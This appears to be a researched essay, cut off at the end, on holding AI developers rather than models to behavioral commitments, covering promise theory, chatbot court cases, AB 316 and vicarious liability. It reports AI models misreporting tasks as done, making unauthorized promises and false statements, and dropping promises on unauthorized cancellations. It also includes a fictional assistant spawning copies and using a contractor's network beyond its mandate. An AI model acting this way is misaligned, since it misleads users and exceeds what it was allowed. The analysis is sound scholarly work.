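# Holding AI Developers, Rather Than Models, to Commitments About AI Behavior

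## What a binding promise provides and why a model's word may not provide it

A commitment about AI behavior is a promise about what an AI model will or will not do, such as that it will refuse to help with weapons or that it will answer next year as it answers today. The party responsible for keeping it could be the model, since a chatbot can produce the words "I promise", or the developer, the company that trains the model and can change it. A deployer, a business that offers a model to others in its own product, may be the developer or a different company. Developers publish documents on how their models should behave, sell versions that do not change, and make pledges about testing and release. Customers, regulators and courts now have to work out which of these statements bind the developers.

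A model's promise may not last even a day, because its developer can retrain the model, rewrite its instructions or withdraw it. The case for holding the developer to commitments instead starts from this problem. Whether the developer's own promise solves it depends on what a promise gives the person who receives it.

### What a promise does

Theorists have tried to explain why promises bind since antiquity, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy records. David Hume gave the classic deflationary answer in *Of the Obligation of Promises*, a section of the *Treatise of Human Nature* (1740). He looked for an act of mind that creates the obligation and found none. It cannot be a resolution to act, because a resolution alone never binds anyone. Nor can it be a desire to act, because people bind themselves to things they openly dislike. It cannot be willing the act, because the will works only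 on present actions and a promise concerns a future one. The remaining candidate is willing the obligation itself, which Hume thought absurd because obligations rest on sentiments and nobody can produce a new sentiment by deciding to have it.

In Hume's account, promises bind because people invented a practice that benefits them. He gives the example of two farmers whose corn ripens a day apart. Neither cares for the other or trusts the other's gratitude, so each works alone and both lose their harvests. Promising solves this problem because whoever says "I promise" expresses a resolution and accepts the penalty of "never being trusted again in case of failure". Self-interest is the first motive to keep the promise, and a moral sentiment joins it later. Hume added that a speaker who secretly means to cheat has still promised, but one who uses the expression without knowing its meaning and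 without intending to bind himself has not. Which description fits a language model is open to dispute.

T. M. Scanlon, a contemporary moral philosopher, explains the duty to keep promises without relying on the social practice of promising. He starts from a general duty to take care over the expectations one creates in other people. *A simple theory of promising* (Owens 2006) quotes his Principle F in full. Roughly, it applies when X voluntarily and intentionally leads Y to expect that X will do something, X knows that Y wants assurance of it, X aims to give that assurance and has good reason to believe the attempt has worked, and each knows all this about the other. X must then do the thing unless Y consents to its not happening or there is some special justification for not doing it. Assurance here means well-founded confidence that the promisor will perform even if the promisor later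 prefers otherwise. It has value even to someone who would have acted no differently without it. Course notes from Pomona College's *Hume, Kant, & Nietzsche* (2023) describe Scanlon's example of a man who asks you to promise not to repeat an embarrassing story. He has no plans that depend on your answer, but he wants to be sure you won't repeat it.

Niko Kolodny and R. Jay Wallace objected that Scanlon's theory is circular: Y expects performance because the promise binds X, and the promise binds X because Y expects performance. *Reviving the Assurance Conception of Promising* (Encarnacion 2024) defends Scanlon against this charge but objects that the theory wrongly implies that some people cannot make binding promises. People whom nobody believes are the obvious example, since X needs good reason to think the assurance has worked. This result is awkward for human beings, because a notorious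 liar who promises to repay a loan surely owes the money. It is less awkward for a chatbot, if its users know that next month's version may behave differently.

The main rival to both accounts treats a promise as a transfer of authority. Joseph Raz, a legal philosopher, held that people have a normative power, an ability to create obligations by communicating the intention to do so. David Owens argues that the promisee (the person who receives the promise) wants the right to decide what the promisor does. Suppose you will enjoy a party only if I stay away, and I tell you that I cannot come because my doctor says a vaccine will keep me in bed. If the doctor turns out to be wrong, I may owe you a warning, but I am free to come. If I had promised to stay away, I would have to do so. Your interest in knowing where I will be is the same in both cases, so Owens concludes that the purpose of promises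 cannot be to provide information. On his view, a promise gives you authority over my conduct, so you can insist that I keep it for any reason, good or bad, or release me from it. Murphy (2025), in *If You Do Have the Power to Promise*, sides with Hume and argues against natural powers of this kind.

Each theory sets a condition that an AI model has trouble meeting. For Hume, a promisor must fear losing future trust. For Scanlon, a promisor must give the hearer good grounds for confidence that the promise will be kept. For Owens, promising gives the hearer authority over the promisor's conduct, so the promisor must have that authority to begin with, but authority over a model's conduct belongs largely to its developer.

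A binding promise also requires some way to hold the promisor to it, a practical condition that the economist Thomas Schelling noticed in the law of corporations. Textbooks list the right to be sued among a corporation's privileges, alongside the right to sue. Nobody wants a lawsuit, but a company that couldn't be sued couldn't borrow, sign a contract or deal with anyone it might harm, because its partners would have no way to hold it to its commitments. The right to be sued therefore gives a company the power to make a promise. Schelling also gives the example of a kidnapper who would like to free the victim, and a victim who would gladly swear never to inform. Both want the promise to bind, but neither can find a way to make it binding.

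### Fact, intention, promise, warranty

Suppose a hospital buys access to a model for summarizing patient records. It wants a snapshot, a fixed, dated version that customers can keep calling while newer versions appear. The developer might tell the hospital any of the following.

| Kind of statement | Example | What the developer owes |
|---|---|---|
| Fact | "In our tests this snapshot left out a drug allergy in 2 of 1,000 records." | Honesty, reasonable grounds, and a correction if the figure proves wrong |
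| Intention | "We plan to keep this snapshot available through 2028." | Sincerity now, and a timely warning if the plan changes |
| Promise | "We will keep this snapshot available to you through 2028." | The act itself, unless the hospital releases the developer |
| Warranty | "We warrant that the snapshot you call is the one we tested." | Compensation if the statement is false, however careful the developer was |

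A warranty looks like a statement of fact, but the speaker also agrees to bear the loss if the statement is false. In effect, the speaker volunteers for strict liability, which means liability for harm without proof of carelessness. A prediction ("this snapshot will probably still be running in 2028") belongs with statements of fact rather than warranties. Owens points out that a prediction never obliges the speaker to make it come true, even if the speaker is very confident and the hearer reasonably relies on it.

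Intentions and promises are hard to tell apart because the same words can express either. "I will take you home" is a promise in some settings and only information in others. Owens discusses a case from the contract scholar Charles Fried in which the seller of a house keeps the vacant lot next door and tells the buyer that he intends to build his own home there. Some years later he sells the lot, and a gas station is built there. Owens thinks the seller may have done nothing wrong, provided he was sincere and reasonable when he stated his intention. By Scanlon's stricter standard, a seller who knowingly gave the buyer that assurance should have said at the time that he might change his mind.

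Owens also holds that nobody can promise by accident, since a promisor must intend to take on the obligation. The legal scholar P. S. Atiyah disagreed, arguing that a promise is valid whenever others can reasonably take the speaker's behavior as a sign of intent to be bound. Much of what developers publish about their models can be read this way, and Atiyah's test is more useful to readers of these documents because outsiders cannot inspect a company's intentions. The test also matters for chatbots. Courts have already ruled on promises that chatbots made to customers, sometimes against the companies that deployed them and sometimes in their favor.

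### Why a model's word may not bind

A developer can change a model's behavior by changing its weights, the numbers set in training that determine how the model responds. The developer can also change the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives before a conversation begins.

A small change can alter how a model weighs promises, as Ji (2026) showed in *Can Weight-Space Programming Alter Learned Ethical Priorities?* with a toy system built for the purpose. The model chose between two workshops, one that a community group had promised to run and another that would serve more people. It scored each workshop by adding the number of people served to a bonus for any commitment, which training had set at about 12 for an ordinary promise and 24 for a formal pledge. Ji lowered these bonuses to 2.5 and 4.5. In test cases where the alternative would help three to six more people,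 the model abandoned an ordinary promise 8.3% of the time before the edit and every time afterwards. For formal pledges, the rate rose from zero to 83.3% when the alternative would help five or six more people. At smaller gaps, the model kept its promises as often as before. It also answered factual questions, such as which workshop carried the stronger commitment, with the same accuracy, so asking it such questions would not have revealed the change.

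Ji designed this model so that the trade-off was stored in two visible numbers, and it is still unknown whether an editor could find anything as simple in a general chatbot. A developer doesn't need to find it, however, because retraining on new examples can change the chatbot's behavior even if no one knows which weights are responsible for the change.

The system prompt is even easier to change, because it is ordinary text. In *Who May Release an Agent's Promise?*, Wei, Shen and colleagues (2026) placed an assistant in a simulated workplace channel, had it promise a team member a task such as booking a room, and then had someone cancel the task. Under their rule, a release counts only if it comes from the person who received the promise (the promisee), a delegate the promisee named, or someone the operator's policy authorizes. When anyone else cancelled the task, OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol dropped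 it without asking the promisee in 28% of runs, and the open model Qwen3.8-27B did so in 64%. Adding one paragraph of policy to the instructions cut these rates to 1% and 21%. Some of Qwen's drops were forgetting, since it also dropped 31% of the promises that nobody had cancelled. The added paragraph helped promisees here, but it came from the operator, and nothing in the rule stops an operator from writing one that authorizes the operator to cancel any promise.

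It can also be unclear which model made a promise. Thousands of copies of the same weights may run at once, each in its own conversation, and by default a copy has no record of what another has promised. *How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) describes a fictional case, set in 2030, in which a household assistant spawns seventeen copies of itself to speed up the internet connection and brings in agents built on other companies' models. Three months later the FBI arrives, because the connection has been running through a defense contractor's network. The small agents that scouted the route no longer exist, and nobody will take responsibility for the one that approved it. The example concerns wrongdoing, but the same problem applies to promises. A sanction deters only if it falls on the entity that broke its promise, and in a case like this no one can say which entity that was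 or whether it still exists.

There would also be nothing to collect, because a model owns no property. The law does not treat it as having rights or responsibilities, although some scholars propose giving AI systems duties or assets of their own. Schelling's remark applies fully here. Even an honest contractor may be unable to strike a bargain if he cannot pay damages, and a model is in a worse position because a court can at least summon the contractor.

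Some promises by chatbots fail without anyone editing anything. *Empty Commitments* (Tang, Shen and colleagues, 2026) describes a chatbot that says it will remind you tomorrow, although it will not run again until you write to it. The study tested five models on 293 requests of this type, including reminders, callbacks and "remember this for next time". With no tools available and no information about their own setup, four small open models failed in 45.9% of replies, either by promising what the setup could not deliver or by reporting as done something that had not happened. GPT-6.1 Sol failed in 4.4%. Better models therefore largely avoid these failures in that setting, but when given a working reminder tool, all five models sometimes promised a reminder and never called the tool.

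### People change too

The natural reply is that people who make promises change too. They lose interest, convert, fall ill or fall in love with someone else, and they still owe their mortgage payments. If being able to change were enough to void a promise, nobody could make one.

The reply is correct but leaves out who makes the change and who remains answerable afterwards. A person who no longer wants to keep a promise is still bound by it, and no third party can make that person care less about promises overnight. A developer can do that to a model, and may profit from the result. Companies are a better comparison than people. A company can replace every director, employee and shareholder over thirty years and still owe on its bonds, because creditors can still sue the same legal entity, which has assets. A promise can therefore survive almost any change in the promisor's character, as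 long as the debtor still exists. After a developer withdraws a model, a debtor remains only if the developer is the one bound by the promise.

Some philosophers nonetheless think that AI systems could qualify as responsible agents. Fleig-Goldstein (2026), in *Meta-Reflection, Normative Commitments, and Responsible AI*, argues that a system is accountable when its commitments to the relevant norms are strong enough. He proposes to test this by whether the system suitably changes its strategy, and still does as well as its resources allow, when its internal constraints change. A model that passed would have a better claim to count as a promisor in the moral sense, and Hume's worry about speakers who do not mean their words would apply to it much less. But the test measures only the current system, which retraining can replace with a different one, and the promisee would still have nobody to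 sue.

### Six questions to put to a commitment

These considerations yield a set of questions that apply to any commitment about AI behavior, whoever makes it.

1. Who can claim on it? The hospital that receives a promise can demand performance or waive it. A statement addressed to the world at large may give that right to nobody in particular.
2. Is it definite? "We take safety seriously" rules out almost no conduct. Schelling observed that a threat loses credibility with every loophole the other side can see, and promises are no different.
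3. Can the promisor alter it alone? If a developer may revise a document whenever it likes, the document states an intention, even if every sentence in it says "will".
4. Can the promisor perform it? A developer can keep a snapshot running or carry out a test before release. It cannot so easily guarantee that a model will never lie, because training does not give control that exact.
5. Would anyone notice a breach? A politician who buys a vote in a secret ballot cannot check how the voter voted, and can only make payment depend on winning the election. Outsiders who want to police an AI commitment may likewise have to settle for whatever they can observe.
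6. What is the remedy? It might be performance, a refund, damages, a fine, or nothing beyond embarrassment.

Few commitments raise all six questions. But a bad answer to one can undermine good answers to the others, and the last two depend on each other, as simple arithmetic shows.

### How large a penalty has to be

Suppose the developer could save $10 million by quietly serving the hospital and its other customers a cheaper model in place of the snapshot, and suppose there is a 10% chance that anyone finds out and makes the penalty stick. Write *b* for the benefit of the breach, *p* for the chance of detection and *F* for the penalty. A developer that cares only about expected money will keep its promise when

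*p* × *F* > *b*, or equivalently *F* > *b* / *p*.

With these figures, the penalty must exceed $10 million / 0.1 = $100 million. A $50 million fine has an expected cost of only $5 million, which leaves an expected profit of $5 million from the breach.

Ordinary damages for breach of contract will often fall short of this, because they cover the promisee's loss without adjusting for breaches that go undetected. If the customers together lost $3 million and were certain to recover it once the breach was detected, a 10% chance of detection would make the developer's expected cost only $300,000. Raising that chance to 50% would reduce the necessary penalty from $100 million to $20 million. Hume's penalty also reduces the necessary legal penalty. If detection remained at 10% but exposure would also cost the developer $40 million in lost business, the legal penalty would need to exceed only $60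 million. A company whose managers feel obliged to keep their word may need less deterrence than the formula implies, although customers have no good way to tell such a company from its competitors.

The promisor's assets also limit deterrence. A company worth $50 million cannot pay more than that, so a fine can deter this breach only if the chance of detection exceeds 20%. For a model with no assets and no future business to lose, *F* is zero whatever the chance of detection.

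## When a chatbot makes a promise: four court rulings

A penalty deters only someone who can pay it, so anyone who wants to enforce a chatbot's promise has to sue a company. The company will usually reply that a machine generated the words and nobody at the company chose them. Courts in China, Canada, the United States and Germany have ruled on such disputes, and the companies won two of the four cases.

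### A promise of 100,000 yuan

The Hangzhou case comes closest to a promise made by the model alone. Song and Wu (2026), in *全国首例生成式AI“幻觉”引发侵权之诉* ("the country's first tort suit over a generative AI hallucination"), report that in June 2025 a user asked a general-purpose assistant about applying to a university. The assistant gave inaccurate information about a campus. When the user objected, its reply stated that the campus did exist and included an offer of 100,000 yuan (roughly $14,000) if the information was wrong. After the user pasted in the university's admissions information, the assistant's next reply conceded the error and recommended suing in the Hangzhou Internet Court. The user did so, claiming 9,999 yuan.

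The defendant had developed the model and ran the app. It argued that the reply was not a legally binding promise, that it had taken reasonable care and that the user had lost nothing.

Under Chinese law, a promise requires a declaration of intent, which is an outward expression of the will to create a legal obligation. The court gave four reasons for finding no such declaration.

- An AI is not a legal person, so it could neither make a declaration itself nor deliver one as the company's messenger, agent or representative.
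- The company had not used the model as a tool for setting or conveying any intention of its own.
- Common understanding and business custom gave the user no reasonable ground to rely on a randomly generated promise.
- No evidence showed that the company had ever indicated that it would stand behind what the model generated.

The court asked only whether the speaker was a person and whether the company had adopted the speaker's words. It did not ask whether the speaker understood them, which Hume would have asked. A company could adopt its chatbot's words, for example by announcing that it will honor any refund the chatbot offers.

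The user also argued that the false information was itself a wrong. The court applied the ordinary rule that a defendant is liable only if it was at fault, and rejected the strict liability that Chinese law imposes on makers of defective products. The court classed the assistant as a service rather than a product, because the assistant has no single specific use and nobody could set a workable quality standard for it. The court also thought strict liability might hold back the industry. It considered that the company had taken reasonable care by posting warnings and using retrieval-augmented generation, which looks up documents before the model answers. The user offered no evidence of a missed application or any other loss.

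The court dismissed the claim and neither side appealed. CTILS's *Chinese AI Service Provider Found Not Liable for Generating AI “Hallucinations”* (2026), an account by the law firm King & Wood Mallesons, dates the ruling to December 2025 and cites a court notice of December 29. The lawyer Ivy Liang dates the ruling to January 2026.

### False statements about fares and doctors

Air Canada lost a case over its chatbot's answer about bereavement fares in *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims decision by British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal. Jake Moffatt's grandmother died on November 11, 2022, and Moffatt asked the chatbot on the airline's website about the fares. It answered that customers who had already traveled could claim the reduced rate within 90 days of the ticket's issue, but linked to a page with the opposite rule. Moffatt bought two one-way tickets for $794.98 and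 $845.38 (all sums in Canadian dollars) and applied for the reduction within the week, but Air Canada refused.

The tribunal treated the complaint as one of negligent misrepresentation. To win such a claim, a person must show that

1. the defendant owed them a duty of care,
2. the defendant's statement was untrue, inaccurate or misleading,
3. the defendant made it negligently,
4. they reasonably relied on it, and
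5. the reliance caused them a loss.

None of these elements requires the defendant to have intended to take on an obligation, so this claim is much easier to bring against a chatbot's operator than a claim based on a promise.

Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal member, Christopher Rivers, thought this implied that the chatbot was a separate legal entity and called it "a remarkable submission". He held that the chatbot was part of the website, and that customers had no reason to trust one part of the site less than another.

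Damages for misrepresentation aim to put the claimant where they would have been without the false statement. Bereavement fares would have cost $979.48 with taxes and charges. The tribunal put the amount Moffatt had paid at $1,630.36 and awarded the difference, $650.88. The two ticket prices in the decision add up to $1,640.36, so the award appears to be $10 short. Interest and fees brought the total to $812.02. Moffatt would have received the same $650.88 if Air Canada had honored the chatbot's version of its policy, but did not have to prove that anyone had made a promise.

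The decision is weaker authority on AI than its fame suggests. Barry Sookman, a Canadian technology lawyer, points out that the tribunal barely explained why the airline was negligent. Air Canada offered no evidence about how it built or tested the chatbot. Sookman also cites a report that the chatbot did not use AI.

A German court has since ruled on a chatbot that misstated two doctors' qualifications. DLA Piper's *The emerging common law of chatbots* (2026) describes the defendant, Aesthetify, as a cosmetic-treatment company run by two doctors known from social media as Dr. Rick and Dr. Nick. In April 2025, someone asked the chatbot on its website whether the two were specialists in plastic and aesthetic surgery. The chatbot answered yes and, in reply to two further questions, gave them specialist titles that do not exist in Germany. Neither doctor had completed specialist training in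 the field. A consumer association demanded that Aesthetify formally promise, under penalty, not to let this happen again. Aesthetify fixed the chatbot but refused to sign, so the association sued.

The Higher Regional Court of Hamm ruled for the association on May 12, 2026, under Germany's law against misleading commercial practices. The association had to prove only that the answers could mislead an average consumer into a decision, not that any patient had relied on them or lost money. Aesthetify argued that the chatbot worked autonomously, that nobody could trace how it reached an answer, and that an outside contractor had built it using accurate material. The court replied that the company had chosen to put the chatbot in front of customers and had enough control over it. As proof, it cited the fact that the false answers stopped after Aesthetify added an instruction to the prompt and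 a filter for the word "specialist". The company's power to rewrite the chatbot's instructions, which also makes a chatbot's own promises unreliable, was the court's main reason for holding it responsible.

The court ordered Aesthetify to stop making the claims and to pay €260 toward the association's costs. Each culpable violation of the order carries a fine of up to €250,000. The court also allowed an appeal to the Federal Court of Justice, Germany's highest civil court. CMS's *Verbraucherzentrale Nordrhein-Westfalen e.V. v. Aesthetify GmbH* (2026) lists the ruling as not final in June 2026, and DLA Piper described the case as on appeal that month. No later decision by the higher court was found.

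### An assurance with no deadline

A contract normally requires each side to give or promise something in exchange. Promissory estoppel, an exception, lets a court enforce a one-sided promise if the person who received it reasonably relied on it and suffered for doing so. Someone who quits a job and moves across the country because a company promised them work might have such a claim. The doctrine protects less than Scanlon's principle does, since his man with the embarrassing story could not show that relying on the promise had harmed him.

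In *Smith v. Substack*, a federal case in California, the plaintiff tried to use this doctrine against a chatbot's operator. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Can You Sue Over Assurances Made by Company's Customer Service AI Chatbot?* reprints much of the December 2024 opinion. Oliver Smith alleged that an unknown author had posted unflattering statements about him on a blog hosted by Substack, a publishing platform. He emailed the company twenty to thirty times in 2023 and received no reply. In early 2024 he repeatedly asked its support chatbot whether the company responded to complaints. The chatbot answered, "Yes, we respond to all complaints," but Substack still did not respond.

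Magistrate Judge Alex Tse dismissed the claim for two reasons. First, the assurance did not specify how or when Substack would respond, so a court could not tell when the company had broken it. Tse observed that, in theory, Substack might still not be in breach. Second, Smith did not describe in his complaint anything he had done in reliance on the chatbot. He later said that its answers had led him to file a police complaint, which he then closed, but Tse did not consider the wasted time and a phone call substantial enough. The dismissal was with prejudice, so Smith cannot bring the claim again.

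Neither reason depends on a machine having given the assurance. The plaintiff fared better in *Barnes v. Yahoo* (2009), where a human gave it, as the US District Court for the Northern District of California recounted in a later suit brought by Susan Lloyd. A woman had asked Yahoo to remove profiles containing nude photos that a former boyfriend had posted. A Yahoo director told her the company would take care of it, but months passed without action. The appeals court held that the federal law protecting websites from liability for their users' posts did not necessarily block a claim of promissory estoppel. Unlike Substack's chatbot, which had described a general practice, the director had committed the company to a specific task.

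Smith would probably have lost a claim for negligent misrepresentation too. The chatbot's answer misdescribed what Substack did, but after more than twenty unanswered emails, he had strong evidence of that.

### Who can speak for a company

Customers rarely know what an employee has permission to agree to. The doctrine of apparent authority protects them when a company's own words or conduct lead them to reasonably believe that someone can commit the company. If a car dealer gives a salesman a desk and a stack of contracts, the dealer cannot cancel a discounted sale by producing a memo that forbade the discount. But an offer by the salesman to sell the showroom would not bind the dealer, because nothing dealers do suggests that salesmen can sell it. Like Atiyah's test for promises, the doctrine depends on how things reasonably appear to the other side.

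A chatbot cannot strictly be an agent, because an agent has to be a legal person. Courts have therefore usually treated software as a tool of the company that uses it. Sookman cites a 1972 case in which a US appeals court held the insurer State Farm to a policy renewal that its computer had issued. The court reasoned that a computer does only what its programmers direct. That describes language models poorly, and the Hangzhou court emphasized how little a developer can foresee about what its model will generate. The Hamm court's argument from control suits language models better, since it applies even if nobody could have predicted the particular answer.

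None of the four courts decided its case on apparent authority, although the Hangzhou court's remarks about reasonable reliance and outward signs from the company come close. A court applying that doctrine to a chatbot would naturally look at what the company had led customers to expect. An airline that offers a chatbot to explain its fares invites customers to treat the chatbot's answers about fares as the airline's own. If the same chatbot offered $100,000 for any mistake, a customer would have no good reason to think the airline had agreed to that.

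Employers' liability for wrongs by staff is a separate doctrine. It concerns harm done in the course of work rather than the power to make agreements.

### What a disclaimer can do

Most chatbots display a notice that they can make mistakes. In court, this notice weakens part of the case against the company. If a customer sues for misrepresentation or promissory estoppel, the company can argue that it was unreasonable to rely on the chatbot's answer after reading the warning. If the customer claims the chatbot had apparent authority to bind the company, the company can argue that it told customers the chatbot could not commit it to anything.

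This strategy worked in Hangzhou, where the company had put warnings on the welcome page, in the user agreement and in the chat interface. Cheng Xiao, a law professor at Tsinghua University whose comments accompany the report by Song and Wu, says the user agreement was another reason not to treat the promise as the company's own. But the court did not accept small print for questions that touch on personal safety or property, which, as CTILS explains, call for a conspicuous warning at the right moment.

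Air Canada never properly tested the strategy. It referred to terms in its tariff, the document that sets its conditions of carriage, but did not give the tribunal a copy of them, and Rivers refused to accept the airline's account of them.

Aesthetify argued that the false answers would not have swayed customers, because people know AI makes mistakes and would also check the doctors' accurate profiles on the website. The Hamm court saw no basis for assuming such distrust. It thought many consumers particularly trust a computer's answer because they think machines make fewer mistakes than people. It added that a company that expected customers to distrust its chatbot would hardly have installed one. The same reasoning would count against a vague notice at the bottom of a chat window. A specific notice, such as "this assistant cannot approve refunds", should do better because it tells customers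 what they can't rely on.

### How far the rulings conflict

The four disputes differed in ways that explain most of the results.

| Case | Who ran the chatbot | What it generated | Loss | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hangzhou | The developer, as a general assistant | An undertaking to pay 100,000 yuan | None proved | Company won |
| Air Canada | An airline, on its own website | A false statement of its refund policy | $650.88 | Airline paid |
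| Substack | A platform, on its support page | An assurance that it answers complaints | None adequately pleaded | Company won |
| Hamm | A cosmetic-treatment company, on its own website | False statements about its doctors | No proof required | Company must stop |

The two companies that lost had made false statements of fact, while the two that won had been sued over promises. This is unsurprising, because a statement can be false whether or not anyone meant it to create an obligation. But the distinction is not a reliable guide by itself. The Air Canada answer could easily be read as a promise, since it named a form, a deadline and a benefit. Moffatt also spent over $1,600 after reading it, so a promissory estoppel claim on those facts would have been far stronger than Smith's. The Hangzhou user would have struggled under any of these doctrines. He already believed the information was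 wrong when the offer of 100,000 yuan appeared, so he cannot have relied on the offer in deciding where to apply.

It also matters whether a company is answering for its own business. Air Canada knows its refund policy and can check a chatbot's answers against it, while the developer of a general assistant cannot check every fact about every university. Two further German rulings show that this does not make developers generally immune. In May 2026, LG München I (2026), a regional court in Munich, ruled on Google's AI Overviews, the generated summaries that appear above search results. Summaries had linked two publishing companies to scams and subscription traps, apparently by confusing them with other firms. Google argued that it was only displaying other people's information, but the court held it responsible for the generated text and prohibited most of the statements. TechCentral's *Google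 on the hook for what its AI tells users, court rules* (2026) reports that Google planned to challenge the judgment and described the errors as isolated. Schebitz's *Google haftet für KI-Falschaussagen* (2026) reports that a court in Aachen later issued an interim injunction over false claims about a senior hospital doctor in Google's AI Mode.

The Munich and Hangzhou rulings are easier to reconcile than they look, because the publishers in the Munich case complained of damage to their reputations, while the Hangzhou user complained of purely financial loss. The Hangzhou court drew this distinction itself. It had to ask whether the company had been careless because the user had not alleged injury to a right such as reputation or property. An on-screen warning also does little for a publisher that never agreed to any terms and may never have seen the summary.

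The courts also disagree. The Hangzhou court thought that the public could not reasonably trust a generated promise, whereas the Hamm court thought that consumers trust machines a great deal. Neither cited a survey to support its claim. The courts also differ on how much a company's care should count. DLA Piper sees the German and Canadian cases as a sign that courts are in effect imposing strict liability for chatbots on companies' own websites. That fits Hamm, where the order did not depend on fault, but it fits the Air Canada case only loosely, because the tribunal required negligence, although it was quick to find it. The Hangzhou court openly rejected strict liability.

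The limits of these cases matter more than their disagreements for anyone who wants to hold developers to commitments. A developer was the defendant in Hangzhou and in the Google cases because it ran the product itself. In Hamm, the court held the customer-facing business responsible for its contractor's work, and the contractor was not a defendant. These rulings suggest that if a hospital built a patient chatbot on a developer's model, patients would have a claim against the hospital. The hospital would then have to rely on whatever the developer had promised it.

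### California's AB 316

California has ruled out one of the arguments that Aesthetify made. AB 316, which became law in October 2025 and took effect on January 1, 2026, added *Civil Code section 1714.46*. Under that section, a defendant who "developed, modified, or used" an AI that allegedly harmed the plaintiff may not argue that the AI "autonomously caused the harm". The rule applies to both developers and deployers.

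The legislature acted as a precaution. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 316* (2025) reported no defendants who had won with this defense. Its one example of an attempt was the Air Canada case, where the phrase "separate legal entity" was the tribunal's description of what the airline's argument implied. Two business groups, TechNet and the California Chamber of Commerce, objected that the bill might stop defendants from presenting any evidence about how an AI system had behaved. A late amendment, described in the Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *AB 316* (2025), clarified that other defenses remain available.

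Those defenses are substantial. A company can still dispute causation, for instance by showing that the customer would have bought the ticket anyway. It can argue that the harm was not foreseeable, or that someone else was partly at fault, such as a deployer that switched off a safeguard. Plaintiffs must still prove every element of their claim. The law firm Baker Botts calls the prohibition "narrow but targeted".

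The hardest cases will probably depend on what the developer could have foreseen. Defendants can no longer argue that the AI acted on its own, but they can still argue that nobody could have foreseen what it did, and a competent lawyer can often recast the first argument as the second. Courts will have to decide how specific the foresight must be. A developer may have been unable to predict a promise of 100,000 yuan to a student, but every developer knows that its models sometimes generate commitments nobody authorized.

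Smith's claim would still have failed under AB 316, because the assurance was vague and he had not relied on it. The law might not have helped the Hangzhou user either, because it deals with who caused a harm, and his claim to the money depended on whether the company had made a promise at all. A developer sued in California over its model's promise could still argue that the words were not its own, but it could not argue this about a commitment it had published in its own name.

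## Employers' liability for servants as a model

An employer is liable for many wrongs that its workers commit on the job, even when the employer did nothing wrong. Lawyers call this vicarious liability or *respondeat superior*, Latin for "let the master answer". If a bakery's driver carelessly hits a cyclist during a delivery, the bakery owes the cyclist compensation, however well it chose and trained the driver. Several legal scholars want courts to treat an AI model like the driver and the company behind it like the bakery.

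The rule covers torts, which are civil wrongs such as negligence or defamation that do not depend on a contract. Breaking a promise is usually not a tort, so the comparison does not fully extend to promises.

### From the worker's wrong to the employer's bill

A victim has to prove that the worker committed a tort, that the worker was the defendant's employee, and that the tort happened in the course of the employment (Huberman, 2021, *A Theory of Vicarious Liability for Autonomous-Machine-Caused Harm*).

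Unlike employers, clients of independent contractors usually aren't liable for the contractors' mistakes. If you take a taxi and the driver hits someone, you don't pay. To tell employees from contractors, courts look at who controls how the work is done, who supplies the equipment, who can hire helpers, and who bears the financial risk and stands to profit.

The course of employment is harder to define. In *Joel v Morison* (1834), a cart knocked down a man crossing a London street and broke his leg. The cart's owner argued that his business never took it to that part of the city. Baron Parke told the jury that a master is liable if his servant makes a detour to see a friend while on the master's business, but not if the servant is "on a frolic of his own". The jury found for the injured man.

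An employer cannot escape liability by forbidding the conduct. In *Canadian Pacific Railway v Lockhart*, a case from the 1940s that Huberman cites, a railway had told its staff not to use uninsured cars for work. An employee used one anyway and caused an accident. The railway was still liable, because its order concerned how he did his job and not what his job was.

This reasoning is hard to apply to deliberate crimes, since child abuse can't sensibly be described as a bad way of looking after children. In *Lister v Hesley Hall* (2001), the warden of a boarding house had sexually abused boys in his care. The House of Lords held his employer liable because the abuse was so closely connected with his job that liability was fair and just. The judges drew on *Bazley v Curry* (1999), where Canada's Supreme Court asked whether the employer had significantly increased the risk of the harm by giving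 the employee that position. The employer in *Bazley*, a children's home, had done so by giving its staff the kind of private access to children that a parent has. In a companion case, a recreation club had not, because its activities took place in public and the abuser had to lure children to his own home.

In *WM Morrison v Various Claimants* (2020), the UK Supreme Court limited employers' liability. An internal auditor at Morrisons, a British supermarket chain, had to pass payroll data to the company's outside auditors. He kept a copy and posted the details of almost 100,000 colleagues online in revenge for a disciplinary warning. The court held that Morrisons was not liable because, although his job had given him the opportunity, he was pursuing a vendetta against the company and not doing its business. The warden was not doing his employer's business either, but the court treated abuse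 cases separately, as cases about the misuse of authority over the victims.

### Why an innocent employer pays

The usual justifications are practical. The employer controls the work and profits from it. It usually has more money than the employee, and it can insure itself and spread the cost over its customers. If it has to pay for accidents, it will also hire and supervise employees more carefully.

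These reasons would support making employers pay for almost anything, so Huberman thinks they need a limit. The *Bazley* court warned that without a link between the job and the wrong, employers would become involuntary insurers. Huberman bases the limit on "enterprise risk", the risk that is characteristic of a business. In *Ira S. Bushey & Sons v. United States* (1968), a drunk Coast Guard sailor returning to his ship turned some wheels on the wall of a drydock, for no apparent reason. The ship fell against the dock and damaged the dock. Nobody could have predicted that particular act, but the government had to pay because damage by returning sailors is a risk of running ships.

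The doctrine is attractive for AI because an employer cannot defend itself by arguing that nobody could have foreseen the worker's wrong. The employer is liable if the wrong belonged to the general risks of the business. In California, a developer sued for its own negligence can still argue that nobody could have foreseen what its model did, even after AB 316.

### The Roman slave's fund

Roman law had a version of employers' liability for contracts. A slave was not a legal person but often ran a business using a *peculium*, a fund that the master let the slave manage. Mukherjee and Chang (2026), in *Operational Agency*, describe two of the legal actions that someone who had traded with the slave could bring against the master. If the master had ordered the deal, he owed the full debt. If the deal only concerned the management of the fund, he owed no more than the fund was worth.

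Suppose a slave with a fund of 10,000 sesterces bought grain for 15,000 and did not pay. The seller could claim 15,000 from a master who had ordered the purchase, but at most 10,000 from one who had not. A master who had not ordered it could first deduct whatever the slave owed him, so if the slave owed him 4,000, the seller would get 6,000.

Roman law let a master give a slave a fund, called a peculium, and held the master liable for the slave's bargains up to its value. The institution served slavery and should not be revived, but it is a closer legal model for an AI's promises than modern employers' liability, because the slave who made the bargain could not be sued. A company could similarly give an AI purchasing agent a wallet holding $10,000 and accept liability up to that sum. Sellers would then know how much they could safely risk on the agent's promises, provided they could check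 the balance and the company could not empty the wallet first. Roman masters could withdraw the money at any time, and courts counted the withdrawn money as part of the fund only if the master had acted fraudulently.

### Putting a model in the servant's place

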